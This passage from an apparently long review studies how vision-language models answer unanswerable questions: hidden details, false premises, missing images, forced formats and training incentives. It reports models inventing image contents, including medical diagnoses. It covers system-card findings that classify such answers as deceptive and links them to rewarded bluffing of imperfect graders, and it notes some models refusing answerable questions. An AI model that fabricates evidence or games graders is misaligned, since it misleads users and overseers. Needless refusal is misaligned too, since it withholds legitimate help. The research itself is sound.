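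| Model | Hidden detail, single | Hidden detail, compound | Unverifiable claim, single | Unverifiable claim, compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 27% | 22% | 18% | 12% |
| InternVL3-78B | 42% | 40% | 39% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32% | 27% | 19% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80% | 50% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 48% | 34% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 39% | 39% | 36% |

Compound questions are a stricter test because the model must also get the answerable part right, but this explains only some of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's drop from 80% to 50%. Its statements about answerable parts were correct 90% of the time, which by itself would lower the score to about 72%. The model must often have declined to give a hidden detail when asked only for that detail, but supplied it when the question also had an answerable part.

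The drop was larger for false premises, another of KoNA's categories. GPT-5 gave an acceptable reply to 63% of single questions with a false premise but only 14% of compound ones. A single question might ask whether four elephants are visible, which prompts the model to count them. The compound version asks what lies on the ground in front of "the four elephants", and the model can answer that without checking the number.

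Qwen2.5-VL-3B did better on KoNA's hidden details (32%) than on VAD-R (13%). The wording of the questions may be one reason. For VAD-R, He and Chen discarded questions whose text gave away that they were unanswerable, while KoNA's filtering checked that each question fitted its category and image. A question asking for the brand name on a tiny jar, for example, is suspicious even without the image.

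Kim and colleagues also tried a prompt that explained when to correct, refuse or express uncertainty. On single questions about hidden details, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 47% to 75% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 80% to 93%, but InternVL3-2B fell from 27% to 24%. They report accuracy on the fully answerable questions only for the default prompt, so it is unclear how often the new prompt led models to refuse needlessly. Two small models that they later trained on KoNA improved much more.

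### When a guess is the better reply

Many of VAD-R's unanswerable questions are about small or partly hidden details. Someone who asks roughly how many birds are on a distant wire may prefer "about a dozen, but I can't count them exactly" to a refusal. The VAD-R judge classifies each reply as either answering or abstaining, with no separate category for an estimate with a warning. Some of the replies that lower a model's recall could therefore be useful, though an unqualified guess at a number on an illegible billboard is not.

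*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* separates cases where guessing makes sense from cases where it doesn't. Its benchmark, SciFigBench, contains 250 charts from scientific papers. The researchers blurred one piece of text in a chart and asked about it without mentioning the blur. In 228 charts, human reviewers had confirmed that the text could not be recovered from the rest of the figure. In 215 charts, the text could be recovered, for example because a missing number belonged to a regular sequence along an axis.

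When text in an image was unrecoverable, Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem 71% of the time, while none of the other seven models exceeded 19%. GPT-5.2 acknowledged it in 8% of cases and gave a specific answer in 96%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because a model can call a label blurred and still guess. In one chart, the blurred label had read "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the chart.

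The two models had described the intact charts almost equally well, so general skill at reading charts doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.2 could also recognise that a chart lacked information, scoring 0.92 out of 1 for declining questions about things a chart doesn't contain, such as a significance test. But the wording of those questions hints that they can't be answered, as with the impossible questions in *TRAPSBench*, while a question about a blurred label is worded like any other question about a label.

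When the text was recoverable, guessing was often worthwhile. Gemini's guesses were right 66% of the time and GPT-5.2's 59%. On unrecoverable text, the models' guesses were right only 5 to 14% of the time, but GPT-5.2 did not limit its guessing to recoverable text.

GPT-5.2 mentioned the uncertainty in 23% of its open-ended descriptions of the same charts, but in only 8% of its answers to direct questions about the label. A model has more room to hedge in a description than in reply to a question that calls for one label. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, mentioning the uncertainty in 59% of descriptions and 71% of answers to direct questions, so a direct question doesn't push every model towards an answer.

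Gemini is not always cautious, either. In *VB* (2026), which tests whether models can judge what is visible in an image, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 14 of 300 items, the fewest of nine models. GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.2, abstained on 78, the most. Gemini still had the higher overall score, 0.727 against 0.625, even though the scoring gave partial credit for abstaining.

### Model size

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison by model size. It tested 28 models on 12,158 unanswerable questions about 2,334 images, and on average the models refused 21.3% of the questions. Among the 25 open models, larger ones tended to refuse more often (a correlation of 0.46), with size accounting for about a fifth of the variation in refusal rate.

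There were large exceptions to this pattern. Llama 3.2 90B refused most often, at 55.3%, while QVQ-72B, a model of similar size, refused least often, at 7.4%. Phi-3.5, with only 4.2 billion parameters, refused 30% of the time. However, Llama scored lowest of all the models on both its explanations for refusing and the helpfulness of its replies.

Comparing models within a family controls for some differences in training. On KoNA's hidden details, the largest Qwen2.5-VL model scored 48 points above the smallest, and the largest InternVL3 model scored 15 points above the smallest. On SciFigBench's unrecoverable text, Qwen3-VL acknowledged the problem 7% of the time at 8 billion parameters, 7% at 30 billion and 15% at 235 billion. On VAD-R, LLaVA-1.5 almost never abstained at either size. Larger models tend to do better, but the gains vary so much that size is a poor predictor of whether a model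 will decline a question.

MoHoBench's 21.3% may not be a reliable estimate of how often models refuse. Zhu and colleagues gave the candidate questions to five strong models and kept only the questions that at least three of the models tried to answer. All five are among the 28 models in the final test, so this selection partly explains their low refusal rates.

About a third of the questions are subjective or philosophical, such as whether a scene of elephants evokes the interconnectedness of living beings. Most models refused fewer than 5% of these. The user may want an opinion, though, and a model can give one without inventing anything about the image. The remaining questions need outside context, have false premises, or are too vague to identify what they refer to. Even if the models had refused none of the subjective questions, their average refusal rate on the rest would be only about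 32%.

Zhu and colleagues also damaged 250 of the images and repeated the questions with five models. The models generally refused less often when noise was added, while lowering the contrast had mixed effects. In Wang and Nalisnick's experiment, by contrast, models rejected more images as noise increased, especially if the prompt offered "unknown". In MoHoBench the questions were unanswerable even with clean images, and nothing in the prompt drew attention to image quality. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models can base an answer on fragments visible through the noise.

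### Refusing too often

Every question in MoHoBench is unanswerable, so the benchmark can't measure whether models abstain too often on answerable questions, which is a problem in some newer models. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about satellite images from four decades, and every answer field accepts "insufficient evidence". That is the correct answer to twelve of the questions, which each model attempted three times. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, abstained in at least 30 of the 36 attempts. Kimi K2.5 abstained in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

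Some of these models also declined many questions that had answers. On 41 questions that required recognising something with the help of a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 46.3%, compared with 8.1% for the earlier GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time.

GPT-6.1 Sol's caution made its answers more accurate. It was right on 92.4% of the map questions it answered, against 77.9% for GPT-6 Sol. Across all attempts, including refusals, GPT-6.1 Sol was right in about 50% and wrong in 4%, while GPT-6 Sol was right in 72% and wrong in 20%. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, GPT-6.1 Sol's behaviour is preferable only where a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

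## Questions about an image that was never supplied

A model should clearly decline a question about an image that was never supplied. It is more debatable whether GPT-6 Astra should have declined so many satellite questions, since Claude Opus 5.5 answered some of them correctly. When no image is supplied, the input contains no visual tokens, and the model has made up any visual detail in its reply. Even a language model without an image encoder could notice that the image is missing, because this takes no skill at reading images.

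An image can go missing without the user knowing, for example when a program that passes work between several models drops it. Asadi and colleagues warn that the failure can go unnoticed, because a description of a nonexistent image reads just like a description of a real one.

### Chart questions without the charts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the model's safety tests. One test used CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, with all the charts removed. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 Thinking.

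OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. By this definition, answering as if one had looked at a missing chart is deceptive, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to mislead. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on requests with missing content, including missing images, so the test resembled its training.

Four months later, OpenAI tested two successors in the same way and separated the results by how strictly the prompt specified the answer format (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

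| Model | Formats not separated | Lenient format | Strict format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | – | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | – | 54% | 88.8% |

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 was more likely than its predecessors to invent answers when images were missing, and traced part of the increase to prompts with strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this instruction exactly cannot mention that the image is missing.

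However, a model can decline to invent an answer even under a strict format. GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about a third of the time under either format, so it must often have broken the strict format or found a way to decline within it. Even with the lenient format, GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 20 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1. The strict format therefore explains much of GPT-5.2's poor result, but not all of it.

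The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret. The December results include no figure for GPT-5, and OpenAI describes the later test as measuring whether a model attempts an answer. Changes in the prompts or the grading could explain some of the difference.

In samples of real traffic, OpenAI's monitors flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Questions about missing images are presumably a tiny part of that traffic, so a model can improve overall while getting much worse at handling them.

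OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports estimated rates of deception in representative conversations but no missing-image result. It also reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context that might be missing in health conversations. Those conversations don't test images, but they give no reason to assume that GPT-5.4 reversed the earlier rise. The image-input tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure how the model handles disallowed requests, so a good score on them isn't evidence of how it handles missing images.

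### Missing attachments

In an April 2026 system card, Anthropic described a broader test of Claude Mythos Preview that used 500 incomplete prompts. Some mentioned an attachment that wasn't there, some contained an unfilled template placeholder, and others referred to an earlier conversation that had never happened. The model was supposed to point out what was missing.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the card, Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material 93.8% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Sonnet 4.6, the best earlier Claude model. In a set of 500 prompts, that is about 31 failures for Mythos Preview and 96 for Sonnet 4.6.

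Anthropic had filtered the prompts for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 tended to invent things. This selection raises Opus 4.6's failure rate, and may raise those of other models of its generation if they share its weaknesses. The test is therefore better evidence that Anthropic reduced a known problem than of how often Mythos Preview would fail in ordinary use. It also doesn't test images alone, since an attachment could be a spreadsheet or a contract.

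Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs. But it abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions that it had to answer from memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases where that model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Training a model to notice a missing file evidently doesn't make it more likely to acknowledge other gaps in its evidence.

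### Two hundred questions with no images

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a benchmark of 200 open-ended questions about missing images, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, including medicine, astronomy, handwriting, circuit diagrams and art. They sent each question as plain text without telling the model that an image was missing. If a question could be understood without an image, such as what phase the moon is in, they added "Answer based on the image."

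When no image was supplied, all the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, still confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average across the categories. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave a specific Texas plate when asked for a number plate, and answered exactly 98 when asked how many people were in a crowd.

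The team then added a common kind of evaluation instruction, which called the model a vision-language assistant and told it to "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With this instruction, the rate rose to between 90 and 100% for most models. The instruction implies that an image is present, and the models apparently answered on that assumption.

A line reading "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Without it, the models noticed the missing image more often in their makers' chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the apps have extra safeguards. With the line added, the rates were similar in both. Although the false line arguably misleads the model, software could produce the same line after losing a file, and the model would then need to notice the contradiction.

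The 60% figure also depends on the grading. GPT-5 judged the replies and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or showed uncertainty. A reply that declined for another reason, for instance by telling the user to see a doctor, could therefore count as a mirage without describing anything. The published examples are clearly invented, but the reported rates probably include some replies that made nothing up.

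In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe five kinds of medical image and give a final diagnosis, 200 times for each kind. The prompt again included a line claiming one attachment. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Part of this bias toward disease may come from the request, since people who ask for a diagnosis of a mole often have a reason to worry. When GPT-5 was asked only whether a nonexistent chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, it reported clear lungs. That invention is less alarming but could be just as harmful, because the patient might not seek further help.

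### Benchmark scores without images

If a model can describe images it never received, it may also be able to answer benchmark questions about them. To measure this, Asadi and colleagues defined the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%.

A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 50%. The team tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks covering medicine, microscopy, academic subjects and video. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were near the top of that range.

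These scores are weak evidence of whether a model would abstain by itself. The benchmark prompts instructed the models to base their answers on the image, and most added "You MUST select exactly one answer," so a model that picked a letter was following its instructions. The scores mainly measure how much can be inferred from a benchmark's text alone, as did He and Chen's text-only classifiers on unanswerable questions.

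The mirage score also doesn't correct for lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that answers 75% of such questions correctly with images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, even though it got no information from the text.

For three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues published how many questions three models answered correctly without images. The table gives mirage scores calculated from those counts and the models' accuracy with images.

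| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 63% | 73% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 67% | 75% | 49% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 71% | 71% | 47% |

On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy when the images were missing. The questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%. After subtracting 20 points from both scores, the share it kept falls to about 52%, which is still a lot for a test of medical images.

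Two of Gemini 3 Pro's scores are below 50%, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that every model's accuracy without images exceeded what the images added, on every benchmark. The counts come from a later part of the study, so they may reflect a separate run. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them. It may rely more on images, or it may have declined to answer more often without them, which would count as an error here.

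Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On test questions it hadn't seen, it outperformed all the leading VLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray, though the result doesn't prove that the VLMs used the same clues in the text, since they hadn't had this training.

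The proposed remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. It left about a quarter of the questions in the three benchmarks above, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so the filter would remove about half of a benchmark even if the text contained no clues to the answers. The filter also keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. If the text still influences a model once it has the image, the model will tend to do badly on these questions, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

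### Why an instruction to guess lowered accuracy

Researchers who want to find questions that don't need an image often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out without telling the model. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions from the same three benchmarks, but in one condition they told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason.

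GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when the sentences were added. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of the 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two. If the model had been picking the most probable answer from the text in both conditions, the added sentences should have made little difference.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two modes. When told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the wording of the question. When nobody mentions the missing image, it behaves as if it had one and draws on subtler patterns in the benchmark, then describes an image that would support the answer. If so, asking a model to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer without an image.

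The fall in accuracy could have simpler explanations. Some benchmark questions may have been in the models' training data. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had already learned something about the benchmark. Adding a sentence about a removed image makes a familiar prompt less familiar, which could interfere with recall. The request for a reason might also have changed how GPT-5.1 arrived at its answer. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism, and the fall in accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

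### Two very different results for GPT-5

OpenAI's 9% and the more than 60% that Asadi and colleagues report look contradictory, but the tests differ in several ways.

OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 Thinking, while Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5 and other models through APIs, both with and without extended reasoning. The versions without reasoning might well invent more. But the reported rates above 60% seem to cover both kinds, and o3 failed 87% of the time on OpenAI's test despite reasoning before it answered.

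Differences in instructions can't easily explain the gap. The main Phantom-0 test added no instructions to the questions, while some of the CharXiv prompts that OpenAI used for GPT-5.2 required a strict format. If GPT-5's test included such prompts, they should have raised its rate or, as with GPT-5.1, made no difference.

The two grading methods can disagree about the same reply. "I can't see the chart, but the answer is probably 4" attempts an answer but isn't a mirage, because it mentions the missing chart. A refusal that doesn't mention the image attempts no answer but counts as a mirage under the scoring that Asadi and colleagues used. Misclassified refusals could explain some of the gap, but probably not 50 percentage points.

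I think the difference comes mostly from the questions and OpenAI's training. CharXiv covers only scientific charts, while Phantom-0 ranges from X-rays to paintings. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to say when an image was missing, then tested it on a similar task. The model may have learned to do this for requests like those in its training, but not for all requests. Running both sets of questions on the same version of GPT-5 with the same grader would show how much of the difference remains. Until someone does, the 9% is best read as a result for chart questions, not as GPT-5's general rate of inventing images.

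The two sources agree more closely about newer models. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model sometimes had a higher average mirage rate than older ones. They suggest, but did not test, that continued training can bring unwanted behaviour along with new skills. OpenAI's results also worsened from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, for a more specific reason, which is that GPT-5.2 prioritised the required format over reporting that the chart was missing. Anthropic's models improved on a test of missing context over roughly the same period, so the decline is not inevitable.

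## How following instructions leads to a confident wrong answer

GPT-5.2 invented far more answers about missing charts when instructed to give only the answer, so the instruction probably contributed. Wang and Nalisnick argue more broadly that VLMs tend to follow instructions strictly, and that this often causes them to answer confidently when an image gives them no basis for an answer. The pressure to answer could come from the wording of the prompt, the examples used in training or the way people and benchmarks score answers.

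### Questions that assume an answer

The question "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" assumes that the picture contains a magazine. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an assumption affects accuracy. For each of 258 photographs, they paired an object in the picture with a similar-looking one that was absent, such as a newspaper with a magazine. They asked directly whether each object was present, then asked position questions that assumed an absent object was there. The table gives average accuracy for ten models, five of which they also ran in a reasoning mode.

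| Question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? (It is.) | 97.4% |
| Is the magazine in the image? (It isn't.) | 77.8% |
| Where is some unrelated absent object? | 72.8% |
| Where is the magazine? | 43.5% |

The models answered that there was no magazine 78% of the time when asked whether one was there, but only 44% of the time when the question assumed it was there. The photographs and objects were the same, so poor image recognition can't explain the difference. Qwen3.5-Plus, for example, was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. In its written reasoning, it concluded that there was no licence plate, continued "But I have to answer the question", and used another sign in the plate's place. It then answered "right".

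However, the position question adds both a false premise and a forced choice between two wrong options, whereas a model can answer the direct question with "no". Some of the drop may therefore come from the forced choice. Asking the model to describe the magazine would keep the false premise but remove the choice.

Some models resist this kind of pressure. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* includes some chart questions worded to make a refusal feel unhelpful, for example by asking for a statistic that scientists usually report alongside that type of data. GPT-5.2 still declined most questions about information that the charts didn't contain.

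### Closed lists and required fields

A prompt can also restrict what counts as an answer, as Wang and Nalisnick's list of ten labels does. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) includes a test with photographs of birds and dogs in which no option names the correct species or breed, so "None of the above" is the right choice. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it only 3.2% of the time for birds and 3.8% for dogs. Picking at random from the four options would have given 25%, so ignorance alone can't explain the result, and the model must have been biased against that option. InternVL2.5-8B chose it 17.7% of the time for birds and 33.5% for dogs, which is closer to guessing.

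*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) asked models questions about impossible or fictional scenes, such as what a mechanical horse consumes, with and without a list of four answers. Both prompts told the model to return "5" if it was uncertain. On pictures of well-known fictional figures, GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time with the list and 89% without it. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 14% and 79%.

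These gains came from a prompt without a list that still told the model to write only an option number, and 5 was the only option it gave. Under this prompt, LLaVA 7B abstained on more than 95% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 97% of ordinary questions that had answers. It was probably following the format, so its abstentions are weak evidence that it recognised the unanswerable questions.

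A cleaner experiment on answer formats used only text. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 language models a social media post that showed the number of likes and replies but not what the replies said, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a structured form where every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank, or in a form with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often some of the models invented a reaction.

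| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The effect of format is clearest in GPT-5.5, which almost always answered in prose that there was no evidence but always invented a reaction when the form required one. The format can't be the main cause for Sonnet and most of the open models, because they usually invented a reaction in prose too. Haiku refused to fill in the required form, so it invented nothing there, but its refusal would probably crash a program that expected a completed form.

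The required format allows no honest answer, so the 100% figure measures whether a model puts the format or the truth first. Usman also tested individual fields, using support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled the required "customer sentiment" field with an invented value in all 20 trials, but never invented a quotation from the customer. The quotation field accepted free text, so the model could write "no quote available" there. A prompt that demands one of ten image labels resembles the sentiment field.

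An extra instruction did not always help. When Usman told the models not to infer sentiment, inventions in prose fell from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task. When the output had required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, although each model had only ten trials.

### What the training examples teach

Models learn how to respond to prompts from the examples used in instruction tuning. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) observed that the VLMs of the time tended to answer "yes" to anything. They traced this to tuning data that contained only positive instructions, meaning requests that match the image.

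To correct the imbalance, they used GPT-4 to write LRV-Instruction, a dataset of 400,000 examples. In the negative examples, the instruction mentions an object that isn't in the image, gives a real object the wrong attributes or misstates a fact, and the response corrects the error. Tuning a model called mPLUG-Owl on this data raised its accuracy on a public benchmark from 55% to 78% for questions whose answer was "no", and from 62% to 69% for those whose answer was "yes".

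Liu and colleagues also varied the proportion of negative examples in the training data. As it increased, accuracy on negative instructions rose and accuracy on positive ones fell. Equal numbers of positive and negative examples gave the best balance. This is good evidence that the training mix affects whether a model contradicts its user. But the experiment only tested whether a model corrects false statements about visible things, such as a woman's clothes, not whether it admits that a sign is too small to read.

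More recent models have the same weakness. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorted false premises into thirteen subtypes and found that VLMs struggled to recognise them. Training on questions with false premises improved recognition substantially. This shows that the models could learn to question a premise, though it doesn't prove that a shortage of such examples caused the problem.

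In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how instruction tuning affects abstention by comparing text-only models before and after tuning. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains over 35,000 questions that call for abstention. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Tülu 3 models, which developers had built from it and released after each stage of further training.

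Tuning on example responses and then on preference data, which marks some responses as better than others, generally raised abstention recall, so instruction tuning doesn't simply train models to answer everything. The exception was questions that omit a necessary detail, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its unstated weight. Recall on these questions dropped sharply during tuning on example responses, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the tuning data contained few of them. They are the questions in the benchmark most similar to one about a photograph that lacks the evidence to answer it.

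A further training stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, lowered recall. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect in two models trained to reason at length before answering. These abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. In some cases, they expressed doubt or made up the missing information in their written reasoning, then gave a definite answer.

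Reasoning had a similar effect in PVFH-Bench. For the five models that Wang and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, it lowered accuracy from 60.9% to 40.2% on questions that presupposed the similar-looking object. When asked directly whether the object was there, the same models did slightly better with reasoning, averaging 81.2% against 79.3% without it. Reasoning had made them more likely to find something in the picture to substitute for the missing object, not worse at recognising objects.

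This seems to conflict with the finding that Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2 abstained more when they first described the image. A likely reason is that a model writing a caption describes what is visible before turning to the labels, while reasoning about a question with a false premise often starts by searching for the object the question mentions.

Size made almost no difference to abstention in the text-only tests. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar average scores, while larger VLMs usually abstain somewhat more often than smaller ones. Some of the benefit of size in VLMs may come from better vision rather than a greater willingness to abstain, since text questions don't require a model to make out an image. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so this comparison may not hold for current ones.

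### Why guessing pays

Preference training makes a model more likely to produce responses that people rate highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference. Wang and Nalisnick cite Sharma and colleagues (2023) on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with what its user appears to believe. Preference training can also reward sycophancy. Someone who asks which of ten labels fits a picture appears to believe that one of them does, so a sycophantic model may choose a label even when none fits.

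Ordinary tests also reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". They argue that optimising models for such tests encourages them to bluff, as students do in exams with no penalty for wrong answers.

To see how strong the incentive is, suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − c(1 − p). This is greater than 0, so that answering pays, if

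p > c/(1 + c).

This is the same formula as the one for deciding when an error does too much harm, but c is now the test's penalty for a wrong answer, which may be very different from the harm a mistake really does. The table applies the formula to a damaged photograph with ten possible labels, one of which is right. It shows the expected score for answering when the model gives all ten labels equal probability, when it has narrowed the choice to two equally likely labels, and when it gives one label a probability of 80%.

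| Penalty (c) | Answer if p exceeds | No idea (10%) | Two labels left (50%) | Fairly sure (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, even a blind guess among the ten labels earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining. One of the labels must be right, so the most likely one always has at least a 10% chance of being correct. Abstaining can therefore improve the expected score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1/9 of a point.

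Guessing gains nothing on an anomalous image, even if wrong answers carry no penalty. If a photograph shows a volcano and the labels are "cat", "ship" and so on, every label has a 0% chance of being right. The incentive to guess explains why a model would label a noisy image of a cat, but it explains a false label on a volcano only if the model is uncertain what the image shows or treats the prompt's claim that one of the labels fits as true.

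Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the required confidence, t, in the prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. (The paper lists 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model would then have an explicit rule for when to guess. Wang and Nalisnick's rejection line asks for "unknown" when the model can't classify the image confidently, and only implies a penalty.

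Kalai and colleagues prove which strategy is best under such scoring, but they don't show that training has led models to adopt it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lends some support to the idea that it has, attributing deceptive responses partly to reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for a confident answer that an imperfect grader wrongly accepts.

Human raters' preference for confident answers explains the confident tone of the guesses better than benchmark scoring does, because a test that counts only right answers gives the same credit to "cat" as to "probably a cat, but the picture is very noisy". In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of language models, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. When a question left out what it referred to, the models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of the 471 answers they attempted.

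### How well the causal claim holds up

Wang and Nalisnick base their causal claim on cases where adding one line to the prompt changes the answer. In one case, Qwen 2.5 3B received a drawing of random lines and a prompt asking it to classify a heart trace. It described a regular rhythm with all the expected waves and answered "normal". When the prompt also told it to return "unknown" if the signal did not look like a heart trace, it recognised a geometric figure and abstained.

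The model could clearly tell the difference, but the added line gave it permission to abstain, a word for doing so and a hint that the picture might not show a heart trace at all. The hint could have led the model to examine the picture differently, in which case its first answer was due more to inattention than to obedience. Wang and Nalisnick write only that the invented answer was "potentially caused by" strict instruction-following. He and Chen found a gap between answering a question and judging whether it is answerable, but this leaves the same doubt because the two prompts set different tasks.

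*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) goes further by changing the model while keeping the prompt the same. The researchers first asked three VLMs of about seven billion parameters to count the objects in photographs, and kept only the photographs that a model counted correctly. They then asked the model to describe more objects than the photograph showed, for example four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models often followed the prompt and described objects that were not there.

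The team looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one token to another. They disabled the heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, and noted when this made the model switch to the true number. They then disabled the most influential heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other two models. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

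| Response to the wrong number | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied it, normal model | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Copied it, random heads disabled | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| Copied it, selected heads disabled | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Gave the true number, normal model | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| Gave the true number, selected heads disabled | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

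Disabling a few attention heads nearly stopped the copying and usually restored the right count. This also worked for colour, even though the team had not searched for heads using colour. The rate at which LLaVA-OneVision accepted a false colour fell from 99% to 5%, but Janus-Pro's fell only from 85% to 45%. The models could still repeat a sentence on request when it matched the image, so the change had not destroyed their ability to follow instructions.

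The tendency to copy from the prompt seems to come mainly from the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different image encoders but build on the same language model, and they share five of their ten most influential heads.

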